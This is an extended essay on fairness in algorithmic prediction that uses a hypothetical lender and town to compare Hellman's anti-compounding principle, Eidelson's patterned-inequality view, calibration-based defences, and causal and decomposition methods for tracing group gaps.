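An obvious objection to the test is that nobody has ever seen a just world, or even one without redlining. The three philosophers accept this limitation but deny that it defeats the test. All claims about what would have happened are uncertain, and we need only reasonable confidence, based on evidence and causal theories. Witnesses in a just world would almost certainly still see suspects running from a crime scene and report them. A postcode probably would not predict creditworthiness in that world, because it does so today by encoding racial differences in access to wealth.

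A more radical version of the complaint is that unjust structures affect everything, so we can't imagine removing one without changing the whole society. The three reply that this is too sweeping, because the optics of a camera and the way a body processes a drug don't depend on housing policy. They list five kinds of mechanism that can make evidence predictive: physical ones, biological ones, patterns of behaviour such as the movement of crowds, social processes that don't depend on injustice, such as supply and demand, and social processes that do. They also point out that the test involves removing an unjust process, not changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed, which critics regard as incoherent.

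These replies work well for cameras and for heavily segregated postcodes. They help less with the social processes in between, which include most of a lender's features. Somebody who changes jobs often may be unreliable, or may work in a trade where employers treat one group as disposable. The test also begins with a mechanism, and a computer searching through hundreds of features doesn't supply one, so nobody can complete the test for a feature without knowing why it predicts the outcome.

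Statisticians who try to model a fair world face a version of the same problem. *Privilege Scores* (2025) proposes comparing a person's prediction in the real world with their prediction in a fair one, but acknowledges that researchers can't observe the fair world and must approximate it from real data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) sets out the causal model behind this work and assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of the variables in the model. But Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that injustice is a common cause missing from the data. A researcher who has only loan files, with no record of where the banks refused to lend, can't safely assume causal sufficiency.

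Arguments about reparations face a similar problem. Lambrecht (2026), in *Reparations, Relational Equality, and Causation*, discusses Alexander Motchoulski's view that a society owes reparations when historical injustices produce present social inequalities. Motchoulski recommends this view partly because it avoids epistemic problems that affect theories based on harm or inheritance. But the claim that an injustice produced an inequality is causal, so it still needs evidence. A lender applying the test needs the same sort of evidence, and for the refused mortgages it might find some in the banks' archives.

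### When the link would only weaken

In the cases so far, the link between district and default has either remained in full or disappeared. Suppose South floods and banks also refused to lend there, and that floods account for 4 of its 10 extra percentage points of default and refused mortgages for the other 6. Without the refusals, South's default rate would be 14 percent, still above North's 10 percent.

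The principle gives no clear answer here. By the fourth step the district passes, because it would still predict default. But the three philosophers say past crime data fail because their predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard the district fails. That standard would rule out almost any social fact, since injustice has contributed to nearly all of them. The fourth step, however, would allow a feature even if 9 of its 10 points came from redlining.

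It would be more sensible to treat counterfactual independence as a matter of degree. The lender could think of South's score as 14 points that would exist anyway and 6 that exist because of the banks. This could change who gets a loan. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 15 percent, the extra 6 points push every applicant from South over the limit, from 14 percent to 20. But someone would have to estimate those 6 points, which is much harder than judging that the banks' refusals made some difference.

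### One injustice or all of them?

The three philosophers sometimes imagine a world without a particular injustice, such as redlining, and sometimes a just society. The choice matters when injustices overlap. Suppose banks refused mortgages in South and, separately, employers refused to hire anyone with a South address, and either practice alone would have kept the district's default rate at 20 percent. If we imagine away only one practice, the rate stays at 20 percent because of the other. Anyone who removes one injustice at a time will therefore conclude that the district passes the test, although it predicts default only because people treated South unjustly.

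Removing every injustice in history would avoid this mistake, but the resulting world would be so remote that we could hardly say anything about it. South might not exist there, or banks might not. The most workable reading removes every injustice that connects the evidence with the outcome and leaves the others alone. It fits the three philosophers' description of the test, at one point, as changing "the unjust mechanisms", in the plural, that connect the two. Here we would remove both the banks' and the employers' refusals, because both connect South with default. The ban that kept B out of North would stay, since it affects who lives in South and not how often people there default.

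Bothmann and colleagues use a different baseline, a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes such as ethnicity have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In that world, group would no longer be linked to district, so the gap between A and B would disappear, even if the town had never barred anyone and B's ancestors had settled in their district because they liked fishing. *Privilege Scores* reports that several fairness measures that conflict in the real world agree in this one. The proofs that such measures conflict require unequal base rates, and base rates in this world are equal.

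The two baselines protect different people. Under Bothmann and colleagues' baseline, a member of A whose family could not get a mortgage in South gains nothing, because the refusal was based on the district, not the group. That person has a complaint under the Counterfactual Independence Principle, but a member of B whom the ban forced to live on a flood plain does not. Bothmann and colleagues accept that society must decide which causes of a person's situation it will take responsibility for, and that this decision determines the choice of fictitious world.

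People who agree on which injustice to remove may still disagree about what would have happened without it. Without the ban, B might have lived where A does now, with 80 percent in North and a default rate of 12 percent. North would then have 1,600 of the 2,000 borrowers, compared with 1,000 today. If nobody had built more houses there, each group might instead have been split evenly between the two districts, and each would default at 15 percent. A's rate would then be 3 points higher than it is today, because more of its members would live in South.

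## Whether using an accurate but unjustly caused correlation wrongs anyone

The lender in the larger town did not bar anyone from North or refuse the old mortgages in South. Its files are now correct, so a borrower it turns away can't complain of a false record. Philosophers disagree about whether the borrower can complain of anything else. The complaint might concern the past, how badly off the borrower is now, or what such refusals do to the town.

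### Adding to an earlier wrong

In 1969 a US appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept black workers out of its better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer whose system carries old discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except so far as safety and efficiency require it. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, revived this idea and argued for a general duty to avoid compounding injustice. Hellman later applied it to predictions from data. The argument has five steps:

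1. Someone has suffered an injustice, and has some trait as a result.
2. A decision-maker takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision about that person.
3. The decision adds to the harm of the injustice or entrenches it.
4. The decision-maker therefore bears some responsibility for the extra harm.
5. This is a moral reason against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

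The fifth step is the anti-compounding principle, which Hellman distinguishes from the duties to compensate victims and to build fairer institutions. A lender that has done its share of both would still have to consider how it treats victims who apply for loans.

In the simplest case, a woman called Amy has suffered domestic abuse and wants life insurance. She is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and leaving her abuser doesn't make her safe, because women who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. An insurer that matches premiums to expected claims will charge her more specifically because she was abused, so the abuse will also cost her money.

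In the next case, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and she lacks skills that employers want. An employer rejects her for lacking the skills and may know nothing about the school. The words "or its immediate effects" in the second step cover cases like this, and Hellman admits that without them the principle would seldom apply. She argues that they belong there because employers choose their own criteria and decide how much each should count, knowing that some applicants have poor skills because of injustice.

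In the third case, employers have passed over Darnell because his name sounds black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender knows that judging applicants by income excludes many black borrowers, so it has a computer look for other predictors and ends up using credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination harms health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new predictors may therefore bring back the discrimination the lender hoped to avoid.

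Darnell's case is a useful warning that swapping features may not solve the problem. It also applies the second step very broadly. Hellman counts his marital status among the direct effects of discrimination, although many other causes lie between a rejected job application and being unmarried at forty. If effects this remote count, it is hard to say which ones don't, but if they are excluded, a lender could escape the principle by choosing features one or two steps further from the wrong. The first town raises the same difficulty, since lenders there turned away the parents of today's applicants.

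### How much the reason weighs

Hellman doesn't think the principle always outweighs other reasons. Suppose someone's partner is violent, partly because of childhood abuse. Leaving would add to the harm the partner has already suffered, but the danger of staying is a good enough reason to leave. The partner's history still matters, and might be a reason to allow time to get help, for example.

Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough in Amy's case that the insurer should not charge her the higher premium. Someone else then has to cover the cost. Suppose 20 of an insurer's 1,000 customers are abuse victims with expected claims of $200 a year each, and the other 980 have expected claims of $100 each. Charging everyone $102 would cover the total, but a rival that charged victims $200 could offer everyone else $100 and take most of the 980. Hellman concludes that preventing the higher premium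 may require a law binding all insurers. Many US states have passed some form of this law.

In cases like Aliyah's and Darnell's, the principle might help only applicants who fall just short of the standard. Hellman accepts that this would change little in practice, but thinks it would explain why many people believe employers and lenders should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups.

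### Bad luck and uncertain causes

One complication Hellman considers is that people also suffer harms that nobody wrongfully caused. In her example, Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. He went to prison for a crime he committed at 18 and is now up for parole. Data suggest that people with criminals in the family reoffend more often. If it seems wrong to hold his family against him, perhaps we also have a reason not to compound misfortune. Hellman leaves this open and defends the principle only for injustice, where she is more confident.

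Leaving open whether misfortune counts as much as injustice is risky for her argument. If it does, then it makes no difference whether anybody wronged Amy, and the principle starts to look like ordinary concern for people who are badly off. If misfortune counts for less, we need to know why an insurer should care how its customer came to be in danger.

The other complication is that the causes of a correlation may be uncertain. Hellman asks only for a well-supported belief about them. Suppose women are on average less creditworthy than men. A likely explanation is that they earn less, and discrimination probably explains part of that. Injustice may also have steered some women into low-paid fields, or lowered pay in fields that attract women. Hellman's claim is that past injustice probably explains why being female and having a low income go together, not that being female causes low income.

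There is also uncertainty about individuals. In the version of the larger town where floods cause the extra defaults in South and the old ban explains why so many members of B live there, District passes the counterfactual independence test. Hellman's principle still applies, because it covers what she calls the indirect case, in which injustice links a group to the feature and the feature then predicts the outcome. If B had spread across the town as A did, 200 of its members would live in South. In fact 800 do, so the ban accounts for about 600 of them, but the lender doesn't know which 600. If the reason weakens in proportion to the doubt, it has about three-quarters of its full weight for each member of B in South, and none for their 200 neighbours in A. To act on that difference, the lender would have to ask borrowers which group they belong to.

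### What is left without concern for the worse off

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be objectionable but doubts that past wrongs explain why. He removes everything else that might trouble us from Hellman's cases and then considers whether any objection remains.

Amy, Aliyah and Darnell are all worse off than most people through no fault of their own. Many people think we should avoid making things worse for anyone in that position. Eidelson calls this prioritarian regard, after prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who have less. Unlike the anti-compounding principle, it doesn't depend on the decision-maker's reasons, on whether the person's disadvantage came from a wrong or a misfortune, or on whether the new burden results from the old one. An insurer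 that charged Amy more because of her dangerous job would still be burdening someone already worse off than most.

Prioritarian regard can't do everything Hellman wants, because it has no particular link to race or sex. It might even justify an employer's hiring purely on skill and giving the money saved to people far poorer than any of the applicants. Eidelson accepts this, and gives prioritarian regard only a supporting role in justifying laws against discrimination.

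Something still seems troubling in Amy's case. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more variable appears to be comfortable with the abuse. Eidelson compares this with Patrick Shin's objection that employers who use race or sex as a statistical proxy exploit correlations that arise from injustice. Eidelson thinks such exploitation troubles us because of the attitude it expresses. Even if the insurer is appalled by the abuse, a customer could reasonably take the higher premium as a sign that it isn't.

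To support this reading, he imagines a wealthy woman who has recently moved to the United States from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about black candidates that is true only because of past racism. The decision can't add to an injustice she never suffered, yet it seems objectionable in much the same way as the insurer's. In both cases, somebody makes use of an injustice.

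### The personality test

If the problem is making use of an injustice, it should disappear when the decision-maker doesn't use one. Eidelson adapts another of Hellman's examples to test this. A state releases prisoners early if they are unlikely to reoffend, and people who were abused as children reoffend more often. Asking prisoners whether they were abused and holding it against them looks bad. Suppose the state instead gives everyone a personality test that measures how prone they are to violence. Child abuse makes some people more violent, and one prisoner fails the test because he was abused. But the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state is interested in his personality regardless of what produced it.

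Eidelson sees no special wrong here. In his view, the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman could answer that the state still uses an effect of the abuse, and her second step clearly covers that use. Eidelson replies that a decision-maker can take an effect into account without having any attitude towards its cause.

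Eidelson presses the point with Hellman's example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor still struggling after a robbery. The new business makes the robbery's effects worse, but Hellman doesn't count this as compounding unless the entrepreneur was acting on the robbery or the difficulties it caused. Eidelson then supposes that the entrepreneur opens a branch wherever there is unmet demand, and that the robbery is why there is unmet demand here. He thinks holding back would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the money more. He asks why it should be acceptable to knowingly worsen the effects of a wrong for an unrelated reason, but not for a reason, such as unmet demand, that happens to be one of those effects under a neutral description.

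In a published reply, Hellman accepted that inequality between visible groups does harm but denied that this explains all our unease. According to Eidelson, she also maintained that compounding injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and suggested that the two of them might simply have different intuitions. She invited readers to consult their own. Eidelson agreed, but added that readers should consider both whether the principle itself seems plausible and how they react to particular cases.

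The prisoner may be a poor test case, because the danger to other people is such a strong reason that it could make a weaker one hard to notice. Hiring gives a cleaner comparison. Suppose Aliyah and another applicant, Ben, lack the same skills to the same degree and are equally badly off, but Aliyah went to the underfunded school and Ben missed two years of school through illness. Unless Hellman's principle also covers misfortune, it gives the employer a reason against rejecting Aliyah that doesn't apply to Ben. It's hard to see why an employer, as opposed to the state that underfunded the school, should treat them differently. By contrast, charging Amy more does seem worse than charging the same premium to a woman whose equal risk comes from a heart defect. But the insurer uses the abuse itself as its reason, so Eidelson can explain the difference too. The principle seems most convincing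 in cases like Amy's, which Hellman herself thinks are uncommon.

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that some of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty. It seems close to one in an earlier manuscript of his, cited by Eidelson, which contrasted Hellman's duty with a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. The later paper's most important objection is that people can compound an injustice without showing any disrespect, and that the proportionality duty then fully explains whatever is wrong with doing so. On this view, the lender should still hesitate before refusing Darnell, but the reason to hesitate is that he is unjustly badly off, not that the lender would be refusing him because of his low pay.

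In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen finds problems in Hellman's wording of the anti-compounding duty and proposes several amendments. He also argues that decisions made with the help of algorithms rarely violate some versions of the duty. These presumably include a version that covers only decisions based on the injustice itself, since a computer that finds a link between savings and default has no information about who refused whom a mortgage.

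### Inequality that follows groups

Eidelson's own objection to accurate prediction concerns its effect on society. He argues that inequality of a given size causes more misery when it is patterned, meaning that it follows visible social groups, such as races or sexes, whatever its history.

Employers can see a person's race more easily than their skills, so if the two are correlated, some employers will use race to guess at skills. Members of the group then have less to gain from training, fewer of them train, and the guess becomes more accurate. Segregation makes this worse. When someone loses a job, their neighbours and relatives lose a contact who might have helped them find work, and in a segregated city those people mostly belong to the same group. Stigma also affects how other people respond to a group's problems. Eidelson contrasts the punitive American reaction to crack cocaine in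 black communities with the more sympathetic reaction to opioids in white ones.

Accurate selection tends to preserve the pattern of disadvantage, because people who have had fewer opportunities will on average do less well at whatever the predictor measures. This would be true even if decision-makers could predict perfectly. But Eidelson points out that real predictors make the disadvantage worse, since members of a disadvantaged group who will succeed often look much like people who will fail.

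The larger town shows how big this effect can be. With correct records, 880 members of A and 820 members of B would repay a loan, so a lender that knew who would repay would make 48 percent of its loans to B. The actual lender knows only each applicant's district. With a limit of 15 percent, it lends to the 800 members of A and 200 members of B who live in North, and B's share falls to 20 percent. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from people who would have repaid but live outside North.

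On this view, the argument doesn't depend on history. Eidelson says the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality, with the same social meanings, had come about innocently. In the town example, the argument depends on whether living in South now means fewer chances and whether the people who live there are visibly members of one group, regardless of whether the town barred B from North or B settled in South freely. His view also covers some cases that Hellman's does not. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, though the height difference between women and men wasn't caused by injustice.

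Under this argument, a member of B has no special personal complaint. The lender has reason to approve more members of B because doing so would improve the pattern. The 200 members of A in South may be just as poor, and the banks may have refused their parents too, but helping them would do less to break up the pattern. Eidelson acknowledges that some people who are equally badly off will get no help for this reason. They would have to rely on general concern for the worse off. Many people will find this the least attractive part of the theory, because the refused borrower seems to have a claim of their own.

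Eidelson's argument also implies that a correction is justified only if it benefits the disadvantaged group. He imagines a bank whose accurate but cautious criteria lead it to make very few loans to black applicants. If the bank relaxed its criteria, many of the new borrowers might default, face foreclosure or bankruptcy, and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. If this set back black borrowers as a group overall, his argument would support keeping the original criteria, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending.

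How likely that is depends on the default rate. Suppose a loan that is repaid leaves the household $10,000 better off. In the first town, the lender could approve the 60 Southside applicants with a score of 60 percent. Of these, 24 would repay and gain $240,000 between them. The other 36 would default, and if each lost more than about $6,700, Southside as a whole would be worse off. In the larger town, approving the 800 members of B in South would produce 640 repayments and 160 defaults, so the group would be worse off only if each default cost the household more than $40,000. The same leniency could therefore help people in one town and harm them in the other. The anti-compounding principle is less clear here, because a loan that Darnell can't repay may leave him poorer, so refusing him might not add to his harm.

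### The defence of accurate prediction

Someone might object that the lender is fair when it treats people with equal risk equally. If it cut group B's score in South to 10 percent and left group A's at 20 percent, two neighbours with the same risk would get different scores because of their group.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* adds that an omniscient predictor would give groups different results whenever their base rates differed, and that this alone would presumably not make it unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains why Hedden still treats calibration as necessary for fairness. Without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, so a decision-maker who relied on the score would be treating people differently because of their group. Benjamin Eva goes further and requires each group's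 average score to match its base rate. In the larger town, the average scores would have to be 12 percent for A and 18 percent for B, and a lender that gave both groups 15 percent would be unfair to A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Lily Hu's objection that an imperfect predictor can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. The first town's postcode rule, for example, is calibrated for the minority and the majority, but its score for Southside is far too high for residents with good savings. Another objection is that fairness can require ignoring real differences in risk. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are less likely to be carrying something forbidden, and many people would find it less fair to search only the riskier passengers.

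In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when no algorithm is involved, we don't think a failure of calibration is enough to make a hiring process unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why software should make a difference.

These objections weaken the claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, but they don't show that the lender treats B unfairly by using district. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) offers a way to accept much of the defence while still addressing inequality. It treats a procedure as non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups, and assesses the resulting distribution of benefits separately under principles of distributive justice. Eidelson could agree with much of this. He says that the trouble with accurate selection "is not really about algorithms or even about predictions",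 and would object to an omniscient employer on the same grounds.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a different objection, that calling an algorithm biased can impose contested ideas of justice on other people. Its main example is a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when the comparison accounts for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which discrimination has made worse for the minority. Calling this algorithm biased in a regulation, an official guideline or a campaign amounts to demanding that the bank do something about it. According to the article, people may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. But the usual accounts of bias rest on two assumptions that reasonable people reject: that inequality is wrong in itself, and that anyone who contributes to an unjust situation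 acts wrongly.

In one medical example, human graders spot 90 percent of serious cases of diabetic eye disease among people who come for screening. An algorithm spots 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in everyone else. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap between them. A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm, while someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone might see nothing wrong. If the algorithm spotted only 89 percent of cases in the first group, that group's care would fall below the existing standard. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* holds that people with very different theories of justice could then agree to object, including libertarians, who could call it deception to give patients worse care than they had a right to expect.

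This argument has less force against a lender who chooses to follow Hellman's principle. It explicitly exempts a company head who decides that the company's algorithm is too biased to use, so a lender could follow the principle without imposing anything on anyone. A law requiring every lender to follow it would be harder to justify under this argument, since Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen seem to disagree with the principle quite reasonably. The argument also requires public demands to follow the least demanding of the reasonable theories, which the article concedes many people will find implausible.

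The history of an inequality may matter more under this approach than under Eidelson's. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes libertarians as calling a distribution unjust if it results from illicit force or deception. The town kept B out of North by force, so even a libertarian could call the result unjust, though probably without blaming the lender. If B had freely settled by the river, a libertarian would not object, but Eidelson would object just as strongly.

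An article on regulation, also titled *Algorithmic fairness*, argues that it can be unfair to make developers alone correct results that come from a long history of racial oppression. It holds that people have a duty not to discriminate, but no duty to undo past injustice every time they get the chance, and that collective action against the underlying conditions would work better. Hellman could accept all of this, because her principle restricts what the lender does to an applicant and doesn't make the lender responsible for repairing the past. Still, the lender or its other borrowers must pay for any riskier loans it approves, and they may have had no more to do with the old refusals than the applicant did.

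The table applies three of these positions to the same four decisions. It uses the simplest form of the defence of accurate prediction, that treating equal risks equally is enough.

| Decision | Hellman | Eidelson | Defence of accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer charges Amy more because of past abuse | Compounds the abuse; the insurer should not do it | Burdens someone already badly off, and may express acceptance of abuse | Fair if the premium matches her risk |
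| An employer rejects Aliyah for poor skills | Compounds the school injustice; may tip the balance in a close case | No wrong from the school's history; objectionable if such hiring keeps a disadvantaged group out of good jobs | Fair if applicants with equal skills get equal treatment |
| A lender refuses Darnell because of his credit history, health and marital status | Compounds job discrimination; a reason against refusing, which the risk of default may outweigh | Objectionable if refusals sustain racial inequality; justified if the loans would leave black borrowers worse off overall | Fair if people with the same score default equally often in every group |
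| A state denies early release after a personality test that a prisoner fails because of child abuse | Compounds the abuse, though public safety may outweigh this | No special wrong to him; he is owed what equally badly off and dangerous prisoners are owed | Fair if the test predicts violence equally well in every group |

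## Tracing how a group gap reaches a prediction

Hellman objects to decisions that add to an earlier wrong, and Eidelson to decisions that keep a visible group at a disadvantage. Before acting on either objection, the lender in the larger town would want to know how much of the gap between A and B comes from the old ban, how much from its own staff, and how much from other causes. Several methods split a gap this way, but their results depend heavily on which explanations the person using them has already decided to accept as innocent.

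### An accounting formula

The simplest method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which takes its name from a demographer who published in 1955 and two economists who studied wage gaps in 1973. It starts by fitting a straight line to each group's records:

outcome = a + b × x

Here x is a feature, a is the group's average outcome when x is zero, and b is how much the outcome rises with x. If x̄ is a group's average value of x, the gap between B and A is

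gap = (x̄_B − x̄_A) × b_A + [(a_B − a_A) + x̄_B × (b_B − b_A)]

Economists call the part before the square bracket "explained" because it comes from differences in the groups' features. The part inside the bracket is "unexplained" and would remain even if both groups had B's features.

Take the lender's files before anybody corrected them. Let x be 1 for a borrower in South and 0 for one in North, so that x̄ is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. In A's records, living in South raises the default rate from 10 to 20 percent. In B's, it raises the rate from 10 to 25 percent. Then

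explained = (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 points

unexplained = 0 + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.04, or 4 points

The 4 points come from loans that strict staff wrongly marked as defaults, and the 6 points come from the town barring B from North. The formula separates the two parts, but its labels are misleading. Analysts typically use the method to measure discrimination as whatever gap remains after they account for differences in features. An auditor who did so would report 4 points of possible discrimination and regard the other 6 as accounted for. After the lender corrected its files, the auditor would report none, even though the 6 points are the historical part of the gap. "Explained" means only that district is associated with default in A's records too, and the formula would give the same 6 points if B had settled in South freely.

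Economists call this the problem of bad controls, meaning features that discrimination has affected. Leaving district out of the comparison only partly solves it, because the auditor would then attribute all 10 points to discrimination, whatever had brought B to South. The unexplained part can also mislead, because it would include a real difference in risk if B's borrowers in South had smaller savings than their neighbours in A and the files didn't record savings.

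The split also depends on whose default rates the lender uses. If it applies B's recorded rates to the difference in districts, the explained part is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 points, which leaves only 1 point unexplained. Three of the 10 points exist only because of both injustices together, since the strict staff did their damage in South, where the ban put many more members of B. Correcting the files alone would remove 4 points from the recorded gap, and undoing the ban alone would remove 9, but doing both would remove only 10. A lender that can correct the files but can't undo the ban has good reason to prefer the split into 6 and 4.

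| What the lender splits | Explained by district | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded defaults, using A's rates | 6 points | 4 points |
| Recorded defaults, using B's rates | 9 points | 1 point |
| Scores from a predictor trained on the same files | 8.4 points | 0 points |
| Defaults after the lender corrects the files | 6 points | 0 points |

The third row shows a problem that an audit of the predictor's scores alone would miss. The predictor uses only district, so two people from the same district always get the same score and no unexplained gap is possible. But it gives everyone in South 24 percent when the true figure is 20. This error adds 2.4 points to the gap between the groups' average scores. The formula counts those points as explained by district, a seemingly neutral feature, even though they reflect part of the staff's unfairness.

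### Which routes are acceptable?

The formula shows how much of a gap is associated with a feature, but not what causes what. Computer scientists represent causes with a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) draw three routes from race to a loan decision. The first is a direct arrow, which represents a bank treating applicants differently because of their race. The second passes through zip code, and they classify it as indirect discrimination. The third passes through income, and they accept it because they consider it reasonable for a bank to refuse someone who earns too little.

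A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome if a person's group changed along some routes but not others. In symbols, for a set of routes π,

effect along π = P(y | do(A along π)) − P(y | do(B))

where y is the outcome and "do" marks an imagined intervention. Suppose we let B's members live where A's do, but keep the strict staff. Their recorded default rate would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25, or 13 percent, so the effect along the district route is 13 − 22, or −9 points. If we instead leave B's members where they live and have the staff treat their late payments like A's, the rate falls to 18 percent, a direct effect of −4 points. These are the same 9 and 4 as before, and they add up to more than the whole gap of 10. Zhang and colleagues point out that effects along separate routes need not sum to the combined effect.

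They tried the method on two datasets and counted an effect above 5 percentage points as discrimination. In records of 65,123 US adults, they measured the effect of sex on having a high income and treated marital status as the unacceptable feature. The direct effect was 2.5 points, and the effect through marital status was 17.5. In 60,421 records from a Dutch census, with occupation as the outcome, the direct effect was 22 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1. By their criterion, women faced only indirect discrimination in the US data and only direct discrimination in the Dutch data. Both findings depend on the choice of marital status as the unacceptable feature. Any effect that ran through education but not marital status counted as acceptable, even if schools had treated girls unfairly.

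The method leaves that choice to whoever uses it. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues name the two options. A resolving variable is one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is one that group membership influences and that we don't want decisions to rely on. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone who thinks women chose their departments freely can treat department as a resolving variable, while someone who thinks they were responding to discouragement may refuse to. In the town, a 6-point gap remains after the lender corrects its files, and the lender still has to address it if it calls district a proxy, but not if it calls district a resolving variable.

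Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that, in general, no test based only on the statistical pattern of groups, features, outcomes and predictions can determine whether a predictor discriminates in their sense, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. People therefore need knowledge from outside the data to draw the graph and a moral view to label it.

Labelling whole variables as acceptable or unacceptable may be too crude. Zhang and colleagues accept the route through income even though they note that some racial groups in the data "tend to be under-paid". Darnell, for example, had a low income because of job discrimination. A lender can have a good reason to consider income, since low income would make repayment harder even in a just society, but the arrow from race to income can still be unjust. Judging each arrow separately, as with the ban and the floods, would be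 clearer.

### What the graph has to assume

In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim add another kind of route by dividing a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects. A spurious effect arises when group membership and the outcome share a background cause, or when group membership is correlated with another cause of the outcome but doesn't produce that cause. Suppose B's families came to the town in a recent migration of mostly young adults, so 60 percent of B's borrowers are under 30, compared with 30 percent of A's. If borrowers under 30 default 10 points more often in both districts, age adds 3 points to the gap, even though belonging to B doesn't affect a borrower's age. Plečko and Bareinboim let users specify which routes a legitimate business need would excuse, so they too leave the moral decision to people.

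Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes group membership, which rules out spurious routes and makes the whole difference between the groups an effect of membership. They also assume that the graph is correct. For their two datasets, a program inferred the arrows from patterns in the data, guided partly by the order in which life events happen. For the US data, they reduced every variable to two values to keep the computation manageable, so a graph could distinguish young from old but not 25 from 35. If the graph omits a common cause, such as unrecorded injustice, a route can look stronger or weaker than it is.

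Some effects can't be estimated even with a correct graph. Suppose South has floods and, because of the old refusals, smaller savings, and the lender wants to measure only the route from group through district and savings to default. For the same borrower, the lender would have to imagine an address in North when working out savings and an address in South when working out flood damage. Nobody has both addresses at once, so no ordinary data can supply the answer. A variable like district is called a recanting witness here, because it would need different values on different routes, like a witness who changes their testimony. This limitation is awkward because it affects exactly the cases where one feature carries both bad luck and injustice.

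*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (Cross and Buccola, 2024) uses timing to reduce the number of possible graphs. A person's race comes before their schooling, and their schooling usually comes before their adult income, so later variables can't have caused earlier ones. The paper divides an indirect effect into channels such as education, income and household formation. Its method attributes to an early variable everything that passes through later ones. In the town, if district came first and savings later, the method would attribute to district the defaults that low savings caused. Cross and Buccola acknowledge that timing doesn't solve the problem of causes missing from the data.

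### Discrimination that accumulates

Many of a person's features are the results of other people's decisions. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, model society as a network of such decisions. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people from two groups differently although the rest of the information about them is identical. Systemic discrimination is the further gap that arises because people discriminated directly somewhere else in the network. Their central equation is

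total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The total is the gap between equally qualified people from different groups, so it depends on what counts as equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study how doctors recommend cancer screening. The economists agree about the facts but measure the gap from different starting points. The first gives white and black patients identical notes from a nurse and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often for the white patients. The second gives patients identical stories to tell both the nurse and the doctor, and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often for the black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a much larger gap against black patients, who less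 often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

The lender also has to choose what "equally qualified" means. When its files are correct and it doesn't use group membership, it treats any two borrowers from the same district alike, so total discrimination is zero if "equally qualified" means living in the same district. If it means being alike before the town imposed its ban, direct discrimination is zero and systemic discrimination is 6 points.

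To measure both parts in real hiring, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms in the United States. The applications were otherwise identical, but had either a distinctively white or a distinctively black name, and either no work experience or one previous job. They recorded how often firms called back:

| Applicant | White name | Black name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
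| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Comparing only experienced applicants would show a modest gap, because firms discriminated most against black applicants without experience. That discrimination also made it harder for black applicants to get experience. To measure this effect, the researchers counted local job openings and surveyed 107 hiring managers about how often a call leads to an offer. The managers' answers averaged 55 percent for applicants without experience and 71 percent for those with it.

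In a simplified version of the calculation, everyone without experience applies for eight jobs, the median number of local openings, and each firm decides independently. About 70 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of black applicants would get at least one offer. If they accept an offer and everyone later applies elsewhere, the average chance of an offer from any one firm is about 20 percent for white applicants and 13 percent for black applicants, a gap of 7 points. If black applicants had as much experience as white applicants, 4 of those points would remain, so 4 are direct and 3 systemic. If white applicants instead had only as much experience as black applicants, 5 points would remain, making 5 direct and 2 systemic. The split depends on whose experience is used, as it did for the town's gap.

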